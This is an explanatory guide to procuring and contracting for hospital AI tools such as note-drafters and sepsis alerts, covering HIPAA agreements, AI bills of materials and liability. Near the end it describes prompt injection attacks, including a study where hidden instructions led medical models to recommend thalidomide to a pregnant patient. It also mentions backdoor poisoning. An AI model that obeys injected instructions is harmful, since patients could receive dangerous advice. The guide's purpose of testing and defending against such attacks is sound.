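| Which outside models and services do you use, and do you have BAAs with those that get PHI? | A51, A52 | Names withheld, or a BAA missing |
| Do you train models on PHI? | S3 | Yes, and the hospital cannot refuse |
| How long do you keep data, including prompts? | S10 | No time limit |
| Who tests your security, and does the test include prompt injection where relevant? | S15, A21 | No recent test, or serious flaws left open |
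| What happens when the AI fails or makes an error? | A15 | Users get no warning of a failure |
| How do you update the product and tell customers? | A48 | Changes without notice |

The set of questions leaves out model architecture, protection against model theft and the vendor's ethics board. These may matter, but a small hospital could do little with the answers. It also omits data ownership and deadlines for reporting a breach, which the hospital can settle in the contract whatever the vendor says beforehand.

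*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, is a partial precedent for a shorter list. It pairs most of the supply-chain risks it describes with one or two key questions, such as how a supplier knows that nobody has tampered with its training data. The advice is about security, so a hospital using it would still have to add the questions about patients.

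The guide's 101 questions don't cover who paid for a model's development or how the vendor earns money from its output. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, describes a Medicare pilot where that could matter. Vendors in the pilot use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and they are paid partly from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review. This doesn't prove that the payment scheme caused the gap, but a buyer would want to know how the vendor is paid. The invented hospital could ask whether the note-drafting vendor gets a share of any extra billing from its code suggestions.

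### Following the patient's data

One consultation illustrates the supplier questions. A doctor at the invented hospital records a visit on a phone, and the note-drafting app sends the recording to the vendor, which stores it with a cloud host and transcribes it. The vendor sends the transcript to a language-model provider, which runs its model on another company's cloud. The draft note returns to the doctor along the same route.

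Under HIPAA, every subcontractor down this chain that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI generally counts as a business associate and needs a BAA with the company that hired it.

| Link in the invented chain | What passes | PHI? | BAA needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to vendor | Recording, patient's name | Yes | Hospital and vendor |
| Vendor to its cloud host | Stored recordings, transcripts and notes | Yes | Vendor and host |
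| Vendor to model provider | Transcript | Yes | Vendor and model provider |
| Model provider to its cloud host | Transcript during processing | Yes | Model provider and host |
| Vendor to error-tracking service | Technical logs | Only if they contain patient details | Vendor and service, if so |
| Open-source developer to vendor | Program code | No | None |

A cloud host that stores PHI is a business associate even if the data is encrypted and the host has no key, so it must still sign an agreement.

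The hospital signs only the first agreement in the table, so it has to ask the vendor about the others. A "yes" to the question about BAAs isn't enough, because the vendor may have a BAA with the model provider that covers one service while its product uses another, or it may have forgotten the error-tracking service because nobody there thinks of it as AI. The hospital can ask for a diagram with a company's name on every arrow and a date beside every BAA.

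The vendor might reply that it removes identifying details before it sends the transcript. If it does this to HIPAA's standard, the transcript is no longer PHI and the model provider needs no BAA. To meet the standard, the vendor can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify the patient, or have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Speech is difficult to de-identify because a patient may mention a daughter's wedding, an employer and a rare disease in one sentence, and software that deletes names and dates could miss that the combination identifies the patient. The recording is even harder to de-identify because voice prints are among the 18 identifiers. The guide therefore includes a question about how the vendor validates its method.

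A model provider could have a valid BAA and still keep prompts for some weeks to look for misuse. The vendor's own retention period would not show this, so the hospital should ask how long each company in the chain keeps data.

### Software and AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. In 2021 the US Commerce Department set out minimum elements for an SBOM, including each component's name, version and supplier, how the components depend on each other, and who compiled the list and when. In August 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft update that would add details such as each component's licence and digital fingerprint.

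The 2021 minimum elements for a software bill of materials suit ordinary software and have no field for training data. An AI bill of materials adds the models, data sources and outside AI services. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants this list to identify which features can use AI and which have it turned on. For a hypothetical note-drafting tool, it might include the speech model and its version, the language model and its provider, the data used to adapt either model to medical language, and the cloud hosts.

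Vendors can list models and datasets in CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main standards for software lists. But they can leave those fields empty, and the practice is still new. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate described AI bills of materials as "emerging" and expected them to help in future. The guide accepts "equivalent documentation", which is realistic but lets a vendor claim that a brochure is equivalent. A small hospital could ask every vendor for the same few items, on a spreadsheet if necessary.

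The lists are most useful when something goes wrong at a supplier. If a language-model provider announces a breach, the hospital can search the lists for that company and find the affected products in minutes. Without them, it would have to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

An AI bill of materials can't show whether the notes are accurate, or whether the model works equally well for patients with different accents. It may also miss changes, because the provider of a hosted model can alter it without changing the name the vendor uses for it. A list that was accurate in January could be out of date by June.

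The list also wouldn't expose deliberate tampering. The Australian advice describes backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker alters a model so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger activates the backdoor. The poisoned model would appear on the list under its usual name. A digital fingerprint can show that a file matches the one its publisher released, but according to the same advice, it can't detect changes made before publication. A hospital using a hosted model never receives a file to check.

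### Why vendors hold back

Vendors have reasons to refuse some requests. A company may have spent years choosing its training data and tuning its model, and a detailed description could help a competitor copy them. The guide proposes that contracts protect both sides' trade secrets. But the hospital rarely needs that much detail, since the sepsis vendor can report how many cases its alert missed without revealing how the model weighs a patient's temperature. If the hospital needs more sensitive information, the two sides can sign a confidentiality agreement.

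A vendor can reasonably withhold some details for security. A full report on how testers broke into the note-drafting tool, for example, could help an attacker do the same. The guide calls only for a summary of the latest penetration test, which seems a fair compromise if the summary lists the serious flaws that remain. The security argument is weaker for the names of companies that receive patient data, because the hospital needs those names to respond to a breach.

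The third reason, that the vendor doesn't know, is often true. The company that drafts the notes may not know what text its language-model provider used for training, and a small vendor has little power to make a large provider tell it. "We don't know, and our provider won't say" is a more useful answer than a guess. The vendor can still test how the model performs in its own product, and a hospital should be wary of a vendor that uses its provider's secrecy as a reason not to test.

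### The federal disclosure rule and its removal

The hospital may be able to get some answers about the sepsis alert without sending a questionnaire. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), formerly also called ASTP, certifies patient-record software. Its 2023 rule requires developers to give users information about predictive tools starting on 1 January 2025 (ONC, 2023).

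The rule's 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients and known limits, its training data, and how well it performed in validation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the definition of a predictive tool doesn't depend on risk, so a developer can't avoid the duty by calling its tool low-risk. The duty applies to tools that developers supply as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The sepsis alert is a feature of the hospital's record system, so it would be covered if that system is certified, but the separately purchased note-drafter probably would not.

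The disclosure duty is about to end. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date and the requirement to manage the tools' risks. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026 in its review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

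ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed 14 and revised seven. ONC retreated from many of its proposals, but not from the one on model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record systems, welcomed several of the changes in a statement that did not mention the cards.

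According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first point is believable, since a nurse answering a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data. But most of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and some commenters replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. Low use at the bedside is weak evidence of whether those teams found the cards useful. The argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because many decision-support tools, possibly including the sepsis alert, fall outside FDA review.

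Even while the disclosure rule applies, a card contains the developer's own account of its product, and a hospital still has to judge it. Earlier documentation was often incomplete. In a 2022 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Lu and colleagues compared the documents for twelve prediction models from the record vendor Epic with published reporting guidelines. The documents typically covered fewer than half of the applicable items.

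The hypothetical hospital should save a copy of the sepsis alert's card before 28 December, because the vendor may not keep publishing it once doing so is voluntary. The hospital could then compare later versions of the alert with the saved card. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, which would restore the duty to disclose them for vendors that agree.

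### What hospitals check themselves

Many hospitals were not testing vendors' claims even before ONC decided to drop the cards. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had done so for bias. Hospitals that had better finances or belonged to larger health systems were more likely to evaluate their models. The answers are self-reported and now three years old, but the pattern suggests that an independent 100-bed hospital is among the least likely to check a vendor's figures.

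Such a hospital can rely on other hospitals for some of the checking. The guide tells organisations to call a vendor's healthcare customers and verify its claims with them. The hypothetical hospital could ask the sepsis vendor for two customers of about its own size and find a third itself, since the vendor will presumably suggest satisfied ones. It could ask the head nurse at each how many alerts arrive on a normal shift, how many turn out to be sepsis, and whether anyone has counted the cases the alert missed.

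## Writing the contract and the patient-data agreement

The note-drafting vendor could answer all of the hospital's questions honestly and still change its practices a month later. In Phase 2 of the guide, the hospital turns the answers it relied on into enforceable promises. These go into the commercial contract and the BAA, which deals only with PHI.

### Why the usual documents fall short

An AI product's behaviour can change without anybody installing a new version, and ordinary software licences aren't written for that. The note-drafting vendor can retrain its model without changing anything a doctor sees on screen, and the sepsis alert can get worse through drift even when nobody has touched it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that without suitable terms a hospital may be liable for the AI's failures, unable to get information about the model, and locked in to the vendor.

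The usual BAA has other gaps. The health department, HHS, offers a sample from January 2013. It covers the subjects HIPAA requires, such as permitted uses of PHI, safeguards and breach reporting, but has no wording on training a model. It also gives the hospital no right to inspect the vendor, because HIPAA only requires the vendor to open its records to HHS.

The guide has 17 sample commercial clauses in Appendix E and nine numbered BAA provisions in Appendix F. This table sorts them by purpose.

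| Purpose | Commercial clauses | BAA provisions | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | 1, 2 | 1 | A written list of what the product and its vendor may do |
| Data and training | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 7 | Ownership of its data, and no training without consent |
| Changes | 3, 11 | None | Notice, testing and some power to refuse |
| Performance | 9, 16, 17 | None | Uptime and accuracy targets, drift reports, test documents |
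| Security and audit | 7, 12 | 4, 9 | Minimum controls and a right to check them |
| Incidents | 14, 15 | 5 | Fast notice and help with recovery |
| Liability | 10, 13 | None | Some compensation for the vendor's failures |
| Suppliers | None | 6 | The same PHI restrictions on fourth parties |
| Exit | 8 | 8 | Return and destruction of its data |

Each commercial clause comes with commentary and sample text to copy. The nine provisions for the business associate agreement (BAA) are only instructions for its drafter, although Appendix F also has five finished clauses, including one on training.

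A hospital should read the sample texts closely before copying them. Under clause 1, production use after a pilot "requires Vendor's written approval." The hospital has to be satisfied with the pilot, so the clause should require the hospital's approval, whether or not it also requires the vendor's.

Clause 5 makes performance benchmarks confidential, so a hospital that signed it might hesitate to tell another hospital how many sepsis cases the alert misses. The guide advises hospitals to call a vendor's customers, which only works if those customers are free to talk. An exception for a hospital's own test results and for safety problems would solve this.

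### Training on the hospital's data

Sample clause 6 bars the vendor from using customer data to "train, retrain, fine-tune, validate, or improve" any AI model without prior written consent. The consent must specify the data, the purpose, the method of de-identification and the period. One of the finished BAA clauses applies much the same ban to PHI.

HIPAA already forbids some of this. According to HHS's *Business Associates*, a hospital may disclose PHI to a vendor only to help the hospital carry out its functions. The vendor may not use the PHI for its own purposes, except as needed for its "proper management and administration". A BAA can't simply waive this limit because, with a few exceptions, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) bars it from authorising the vendor to use PHI in a way that would break the privacy rule if the hospital did the same.

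So if the invented hospital's BAA never mentioned training, the note-drafting vendor would not be allowed to train a general-purpose model on the hospital's consultations. An article by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) quotes the health department as saying, in answer to a similar question about data mining, that the contract must explicitly identify the uses it permits.

The vendor might still argue that the agreement lets it train models on PHI. HHS's sample BAA includes optional wording that allows any use "necessary to perform the services", and a vendor could contend that improving the model is part of the service. It could also point to data aggregation, another optional permission in the sample. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines this as combining several customers' PHI for analyses that relate to those customers' own healthcare operations. Training a shared model on notes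 from 50 hospitals is somewhat similar, but less so once the vendor sells the model to a hospital outside that group. If the contract expressly bans training, the hospital doesn't have to argue either point.

The word "validate" makes the ban in clause 6 too broad, however. Clause 16 requires the vendor to monitor the model continuously for drift and revalidate it at least once a year. The invented hospital's own data are the best for checking its sepsis alert, but clause 6 would forbid the vendor to use them without a separate consent. The hospital could fix this by allowing validation and drift checks that serve only its own installation.

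Vendors have a reasonable case for learning from customers' data. A doctor who corrects "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty" shows the vendor where its model fails. Without such corrections, a model trained on recordings from large city hospitals may keep mishearing rural accents, and small hospitals would get the worse product. Each hospital also benefits from the data that others share, so one that always refuses to share is relying on data from other hospitals' patients.

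The task group accepts part of this argument and tells organisations to balance a vendor's need to improve its model against data protection. The invented hospital might let the vendor use doctors' corrections for one year, with names removed and without the surrounding conversation. It should decide before training starts, because deleting a recording is far easier than removing what a model has learned from it.

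### Data without names

De-identified data need separate wording. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* explains that removing identifiers is a use of PHI, so a vendor may do it only if the BAA allows it. But once the data meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, the vendor may use them for any purpose that other laws permit.

One sentence in a BAA can therefore remove much of the protection. If the hospital in our example signs a vendor's form that says "Business Associate may de-identify PHI", HIPAA will not stop the vendor from training on the de-identified transcripts or selling them.

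The guide's clauses only partly prevent a vendor from training a model on de-identified transcripts. The BAA bans training on PHI, and de-identified transcripts aren't PHI, although a hospital could argue that removing names in order to train a model is itself a use of PHI for training. BAA provision 3 sets conditions for using de-identified data, such as documenting the method and never trying to re-identify anybody, but doesn't ban its use. The commercial clauses may reach further because they protect "Customer Data", including insights derived from it, but the sample text doesn't specify whether de-identified copies count.

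The hospital can close the gap by adding a sentence to the BAA that forbids the vendor from de-identifying PHI unless the service requires it, and a sentence to the contract that defines customer data to include de-identified and combined data.

The second sentence also matters for fourth parties. If the note-drafting vendor properly de-identifies the transcripts before sending them to the language-model company, only a contract can limit what that company does with them. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, as HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* confirms for cloud providers.

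### Approving changes to the model

Under the commentary on clause 3, the vendor needs the hospital's approval before changing the model's architecture, default security settings, the way the product processes data or its connections to other systems. The sample text is weaker because it lets the hospital delay or reject only updates that "do not meet validation criteria". A hospital that hasn't written any criteria may therefore have no grounds to refuse.

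Clause 11 is stricter about PHI. If the vendor changes the model in a way that affects PHI, or changes an outside AI service that processes PHI, the two sides must amend the contract. The hospital must also approve the change and get an updated privacy assessment. This would be sensible if the note-drafting vendor wanted to start sending recordings to a new company. But a new version of the language model might also count as a change that "affects PHI", and a vendor that updates its model every month would have to amend its contract with each customer twelve times a year.

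Such a veto may not be practical for a hosted product. A vendor with 400 customers probably runs one or two versions of its model, and it won't keep an old one running for a 100-bed hospital. It may be unable to if the language-model company has retired that version.

A small hospital could ask instead for a month's notice, access to the new version for testing, and a right to switch the feature off. If the new version performs worse, the hospital could leave without a penalty and get back any prepaid fees. This prevents the vendor from charging for a product the hospital no longer trusts, though it doesn't keep the old model running. Checking an update belongs to a later phase.

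### Passing duties to suppliers

HIPAA requires the vendor, not the hospital, to bind subcontractors to the same restrictions on protected health information (PHI) that apply to the vendor. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the commentary in which the Department of Health and Human Services explains this.

BAA provision 6 expressly applies the duty to AI platforms such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud companies. The vendor must have a BAA with each provider before any PHI reaches that provider. Provision 9 lets the hospital check that those agreements exist.

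The guide gives little sample text for the rest of its advice on suppliers. In Phase 2, the task group recommends a full inventory of outside AI services, notice when they change, and a right for the hospital to approve or reject particular subcontractors. None of the 17 commercial clauses is devoted to these points. Clause 11 covers changes of AI supplier that involve PHI, but the hospital would have to draft the rest.

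The hospital would also have to consider promises unrelated to PHI. Suppose the note-drafting vendor promises the hospital 30 days' notice of a new model, but the language-model company promises the vendor only 14. The vendor will break its promise the first time the language-model company gives only 14 days' notice. The hospital could ask what notice the language-model company has agreed to give, then either accept that period or make the vendor compensate it for the difference.

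### Conflicting deadlines

The guide has several time limits for notices, spread over Phase 2, Phase 5 and the two appendices.

| Event | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 30 days before release | Phase 2, clause 3 |
| Security patch | 72 hours | Phase 2, commentary on clause 3 |
| Security incident | 24–48 hours | Phase 2 |
| Security incident, model failure or performance anomaly | 2 hours if Critical, 24 hours otherwise | Clause 14; Phase 5 gives 2–24 hours |
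| AI-related incident under the BAA | 2 days after discovery | BAA provision 5 |
| Performance drop beyond an agreed limit | 48 hours | Clause 16 |
| Death, serious injury or near-harm event | Immediately | Clause 10 |
| Breach of unsecured PHI | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovery | HIPAA |

The last row comes from the federal breach rule, eCFR's *Notification by a business associate*. All of the guide's incident deadlines are much shorter, which HIPAA allows. HHS's sample BAA suggests that the parties may want a stricter deadline.

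Sixty days is long because the periods can add up along a supply chain. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* sets out the hospital's own limit for telling patients, which is 60 days from discovery. If the language-model company took 60 days to tell the note-drafting vendor, the vendor took 60 to tell the hospital and the hospital took 60 to tell its patients, the patients would hear about the breach after 180 days. Delays that long could well be unreasonable, and so illegal, but no one would have missed a fixed deadline. With a two-day limit on the first two links, the maximum would be 64 days. For that limit to cover the first link, the hospital needs the vendor to put it into the vendor's own agreement with the language-model company.

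The hospital also has a legal reason to want early notice. If the vendor counts as the hospital's agent, the hospital's own 60-day notification period starts when the vendor discovers a breach, even if the vendor hasn't told anyone.

However, the guide's reporting deadlines conflict. If an attacker steals consultation transcripts through the note-drafting tool and the incident is Critical, clause 14 gives the vendor two hours to report it, but the BAA gives it two days. Many BAAs state that they override the commercial contract where PHI is concerned, so a hospital that copied both texts could lose the two-hour limit for the incidents where it matters most. Similarly, a sudden drop in the sepsis alert's performance could count as an "anomaly", which the vendor must report within 24 hours, or as drift, which it must report within 48.

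"Critical" is also ambiguous, because the guide uses it both for an impact tier and for the severity of an incident. The invented note-drafter is in the Medium tier, so its vendor could argue that no incident involving it is Critical.

The guide uses the 72-hour limit for patches in two senses. In Phase 2, it is the notice a vendor gives before a security patch. In the commentary on clause 3, it seems to be the time a vendor has to deliver an emergency patch. The sample text of clause 3 doesn't include the limit in either sense. It requires release notes for all changes, including security updates, at least 30 days before deployment, so a vendor that followed it literally would leave a known flaw open for a month.

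A drafter can avoid all these problems with one schedule of deadlines that both documents refer to. It would define each severity level by its effect on patients and data, allow emergency patches immediately, and apply the shorter limit where two overlap. It would also specify when the time starts, which Clause 14 doesn't do. The drafter could use the HIPAA rule's definition, which is the first day on which the vendor knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A two-hour limit would need to run from the hour instead of the day.

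A vendor can warn the hospital within two hours but can't explain the problem that quickly. The hospital could accept a first message that only identifies the product and advises staff to stop using it, with the details to follow. HIPAA similarly requires a vendor to supply further information about a breach as it becomes available.

### What an outage costs the vendor

Under sample clause 9, the vendor promises 99.9% uptime each month and a 5% service credit for every 0.1% shortfall. In a 30-day month, the vendor can therefore be down for 43.2 minutes without owing a credit.

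Suppose the hospital pays $5,000 a month for the note-drafting tool, and the tool fails for four hours. Those 240 minutes are about 0.56% of the month, so uptime is about 99.44%. That is 0.46 percentage points below the target. The shortfall includes four full steps of 0.1 points, so the hospital gets a 20% credit, or $1,000.

The vendor might calculate this differently, because the clause doesn't specify how to treat part of a step. A proportional credit would be 22.8%, and rounding up would make it 25%. The clause also doesn't specify what the percentage applies to, and it sets no cap. If the percentage applies to the monthly fee, about 15 hours of downtime would cancel the whole fee, and after that the vendor would owe more than it had charged. Most vendors would presumably ask for a cap.

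Scheduled maintenance doesn't count as downtime, and the sample text puts no limit on its length or timing. The vendor could schedule four hours of maintenance for a Tuesday morning and owe nothing. The hospital should restrict maintenance to nights or weekends and cap the monthly total.

A larger weakness is that the credit applies only to uptime. The clause also guarantees a minimum accuracy but sets no credit for missing it, so under this formula a vendor owes nothing if its tool runs all month but writes inaccurate notes.

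Accuracy can also be a poor measure. If three in every 100 inpatients developed sepsis, an alert that never went off would be 97% accurate. The hospital should write into the contract the share of sepsis cases the alert must catch and the share of its alerts that may be false. It can do this because the commentary on the sample text allows measures other than accuracy.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

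A liability cap is the most that one side can owe the other under a contract. The task group warns against "inappropriately capping damages" for AI-related patient harm in its commentary on clause 10. But the sample text caps the vendor's liability and does not include patient harm among the four exceptions, which are breaches of confidentiality or data security, infringement of intellectual property, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law.

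Suppose the note-drafting tool leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note without noticing, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. The patient dies, and the hospital settles with the family for $2 million. The vendor was negligent, but not grossly negligent, and no data leaked. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, $60,000, the hospital and its insurers bear the other $1.94 million. The cap would not apply if the tool had leaked the patient's record instead.

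In clause 13, the vendor agrees to indemnify the hospital (cover its losses when somebody else sues) for claims that arise from AI-generated outputs, but only "subject to Customer's proper use". If a doctor missed an error in a draft, the vendor would argue that this was improper use, because its instructions tell doctors to check every draft. The guide's sample policy has the same rule, so the hospital's own policy may support the vendor's argument. It would help the hospital if the contract stated that failing to spot an error is not in itself improper use.

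Even a valid indemnity may be worth no more than $60,000, because the cap on the vendor's total liability "under this Agreement" probably applies to indemnity payments. Clause 13 leaves any separate limit for the parties to fill in.

The sample cap also protects only the vendor, although the task group recommends mutual protection in Phase 2. The hospital agrees to indemnify the vendor for misuse of the product, with no limit on the amount. A hospital that copied clauses 10 and 13 as written would therefore have less protection than the vendor.

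None of these terms binds the patient, so the family can still sue the doctor and the hospital. State law and the facts of the case determine how a court divides the blame and whether the vendor is directly liable. The contract matters afterwards, when the hospital tries to recover some of what it paid from the vendor. If the hospital agreed to a low cap on the vendor's liability, it must bear any losses above that cap, even those caused by the vendor's mistakes.

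The vendor also has good reasons to want a cap. It receives $60,000 a year from this hospital and could face a claim for many times that amount. One faulty update would reach all its customers on the same day, so the claims could arrive together. The vendor doesn't choose the doctors or see whether they read the drafts. Unlimited liability would raise its prices, and if it is a small company, a few large judgments would bankrupt it and leave the hospital with nothing to collect.

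These arguments support some limit, but not one as low as a year's fees. Only the vendor can correct the model, and only the vendor sees errors from all its customers, so it should have a financial reason to look for them. A common compromise in commercial contracts is a second, higher cap for certain losses. The hospital could ask for a higher cap for injury to patients, set at the amount of the vendor's liability insurance, and for proof that the policy doesn't exclude AI.

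### Which laws to cite

The guide wrongly lists the PATCH Act of 2022 as law. The House bill got no further than a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *PATCH Act of 2022* (2022). It would have added a "section 524B" to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to its text in Bill Sponsor's *Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care Act of 2022* (2022). The spending act of December 2022 did add a section with that number, which may explain the error.

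According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, section 524B applies only to companies that have sought the agency's authorisation since 29 March 2023 for a device that can connect to the internet. The note-drafting tool isn't a medical device, so a promise to comply with section 524B wouldn't require its vendor to do anything. The maker of a covered device gives its list of software components to the FDA, so a hospital that wants a copy has to ask for one in the contract.

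The sample text of clause 7 doesn't mention the PATCH Act, so a hospital that copies only the clause will avoid the error.

The proposed HIPAA Security Rule is also unsafe to cite as law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the health department has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. The proposal would make organisations revise their BAAs, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The hospital can ask now for a contract term requiring the yearly proof of safeguards that the proposal would require, and add a promise that both sides will amend the BAA if the rule changes.

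### What a small hospital can negotiate

Good contract wording is of little use if the vendor refuses to sign it. The task group complains of vendors that won't compromise but doesn't indicate how many there are. Contracts between hospitals and AI vendors are often confidential, so a hospital can't easily find out what terms others have obtained.

An earlier project by the council gives some indirect evidence about bargaining power. The council's *Model Contract-Language for MedTech Cybersecurity* (2025) is the second version of a contract for buying medical devices. The original task group of 50 included care providers, device makers and group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many hospitals at once. The group took almost two years to agree on security terms alone. A 100-bed hospital with one part-time lawyer could not repeat that with each of its vendors.

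The council describes the device contract as "pre-negotiated" by some of the largest companies on both sides. A hospital can therefore tell a device maker that the maker's own industry helped write the terms. The large record-system and language-model companies did not help write the AI clauses, so a hospital cannot make the same argument to them. The device contract had about 1,500 downloads after its release in 2022, which shows interest but not how many hospitals got a vendor to sign it.

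The invented hospital again has more leverage over the note-drafting vendor than over the patient-record vendor, because other companies sell similar note-drafting tools. Replacing the whole patient-record system over one clause about its sepsis alert wouldn't make sense. The hospital's best chance with the patient-record vendor is to negotiate at renewal, either together with other customers or through a purchasing group.

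A small hospital also has to decide which terms to give up. It could give up the right to inspect the vendor's premises (clause 12) and accept an independent audit report instead, since it is unlikely ever to send an auditor. It could also do without quarterly business reviews and a veto over updates. It should hold out for the ban on training (including the wording on de-identified data), notice of model changes with a way to switch the feature off, the names of suppliers that receive PHI, fast notice of incidents, and a separate liability cap for injury to patients. It can't give up the BAA, which HIPAA requires.

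The device contract includes a method for handling terms that a vendor can't meet yet. The two sides record what the product can do today, set a date for the missing capability, and schedule a review. The council's example is a login feature that the maker plans to deliver within 24 months. The invented hospital could use the same approach if the sepsis vendor can't yet report drift. The contract would give the vendor a year to add that feature, require a manual check of the alert's results every quarter until then, and let the hospital stop paying for the alert if the vendor misses the date.

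## Testing the product before it goes live

After signing the contract, the hospital has to test whether the note-drafting tool works with its own patients, doctors and computers. This is Phase 3 of the guide, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council says it covers one of the riskiest periods in an AI product's life. The sepsis alert went live years ago without this testing. Because it is rated High, it needs a formal evaluation, which the hospital has to carry out while nurses keep using it.

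### The threat model

A threat model is a written list of the ways an attacker or an accident could make a product do harm. For each threat, the hospital records how likely it is, what harm it would do, and which control should prevent it. Ordinary security scanners look for mistakes in program code, but the task group warns that AI vulnerabilities are "often behavioral, not syntactic." A language model can follow instructions from the wrong person even when its code has no mistakes.

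The guide describes threats in four settings. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Setting | Threats in the guide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Leaks of PHI through manipulated prompts or AI-assisted searches | A clerk's question to a search assistant brings up a record the clerk may not open |
| Decision support | Tampered models and misleading inputs | Someone alters the feed of vital signs, and a sepsis score stays low |
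| Patient chatbots | Users who talk the chatbot into releasing data | A caller poses as a patient's husband and learns the date of her appointment |
| Note-drafting tools | Leaked conversations, spoken commands, unauthorised collection of data | A relative's remark during the visit changes a dose in the draft |

The note-drafting tool belongs in the first row as well as the last, because it connects to the record system.

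The guide's table of responsibilities assigns threat modelling to the vendor and lists the hospital's chief information security officer only as someone to keep informed. That fits badly with the main text, which tells the hospital to map threats at each connection in its own environment. The vendor knows how its model handles a transcript, but not which doctors share a phone or which parts of the record the tool can open. The hospital could ask the vendor for a first draft of the threat model and add the local details itself.

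### A newer OWASP list

The guide organises much of the threat model around OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on large language models. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The guide reproduces version 2.0 of the list, the 2025 edition, and tells readers to check whether that edition is still current.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list for AI applications on 3 August 2026, less than four months after the guide came out. A hospital should search for the list by name, because one of the guide's links leads to OWASP's separate list for ordinary web applications.

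Most of the risks are the same, but the order has changed. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more access or freedom than it needs, was sixth in the guide's version. The broader "hidden context exposure" replaces "system prompt leakage" and also covers tool descriptions and policies that a developer gives the model but doesn't intend users to see. A hospital that has already finished an assessment with the old list could add that risk and recheck permissions without starting again.

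Contributors to the new ranking compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents, according to the OWASP (2026) announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite few recorded incidents. Attacks may be rare, or victims may not recognise them. The ranking covers all industries, so hospitals can't rely on it to rank dangers to patients.

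The list is also a poor fit for the sepsis alert, because the alert is a predictive model that takes no written instructions. The task group tells organisations to adapt the method to other kinds of AI. The alert is more likely to have problems with late, missing or wrong measurements.

Four of the ten risks matter most for the note-drafting tool: prompt injection, disclosure of patient data, false information and excessive agency.

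### Commands in speech and documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the patient's words as text, and it can confuse the two. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where a user gives the model the command, from indirect injection, where the command is in material the model reads. The note-drafting tool would be exposed to indirect injection if it also read referral letters, since *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) notes that attackers can hide instructions in images and in a file's metadata.

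For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, a program secretly added instructions meant to make the model recommend an unsuitable treatment. The models recommended it in 102 of those 108 conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. Two models recommended it in all 36 of their altered conversations, and the third did so in 30 of 36.

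The researchers then tested three leading models on one extreme case, in which the hidden instructions promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. The attack worked in 14 of 15 attempts. None of the models gave the unsafe advice without the attack, so safe behaviour in a normal demonstration is weak evidence of how a model behaves under attack.

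The success rates don't apply directly to note-drafting. The attack on the larger models relied on malicious code already altering messages in the user's browser, which is harder to arrange than speaking near a microphone. The models were giving advice directly to patients, while a doctor at the invented hospital would read each draft. Newer models have come out since.

The hospital can run a small test of its own. Two staff members act out visits and include remarks that sound like instructions to the software, at different points and in different voices. They repeat each script several times because a language model may respond differently to the same words. If a remark changes a drug, a dose or an allergy in the draft, the vendor must fix the problem before release.

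### Patient data in the wrong place

The tool could also reveal PHI without any attack, for instance by carrying details from one visit into the next patient's note. To check for this, testers can record back-to-back visits with two made-up patients, each with an unusual job and illness, and search each note for the other patient's details.

Limiting which records the tool can open protects against more than filtering its output does. Nobody can trick the tool into listing every patient with HIV if it can open only the current patient's record. When it can search the whole database, the hospital depends on the model to refuse the request.

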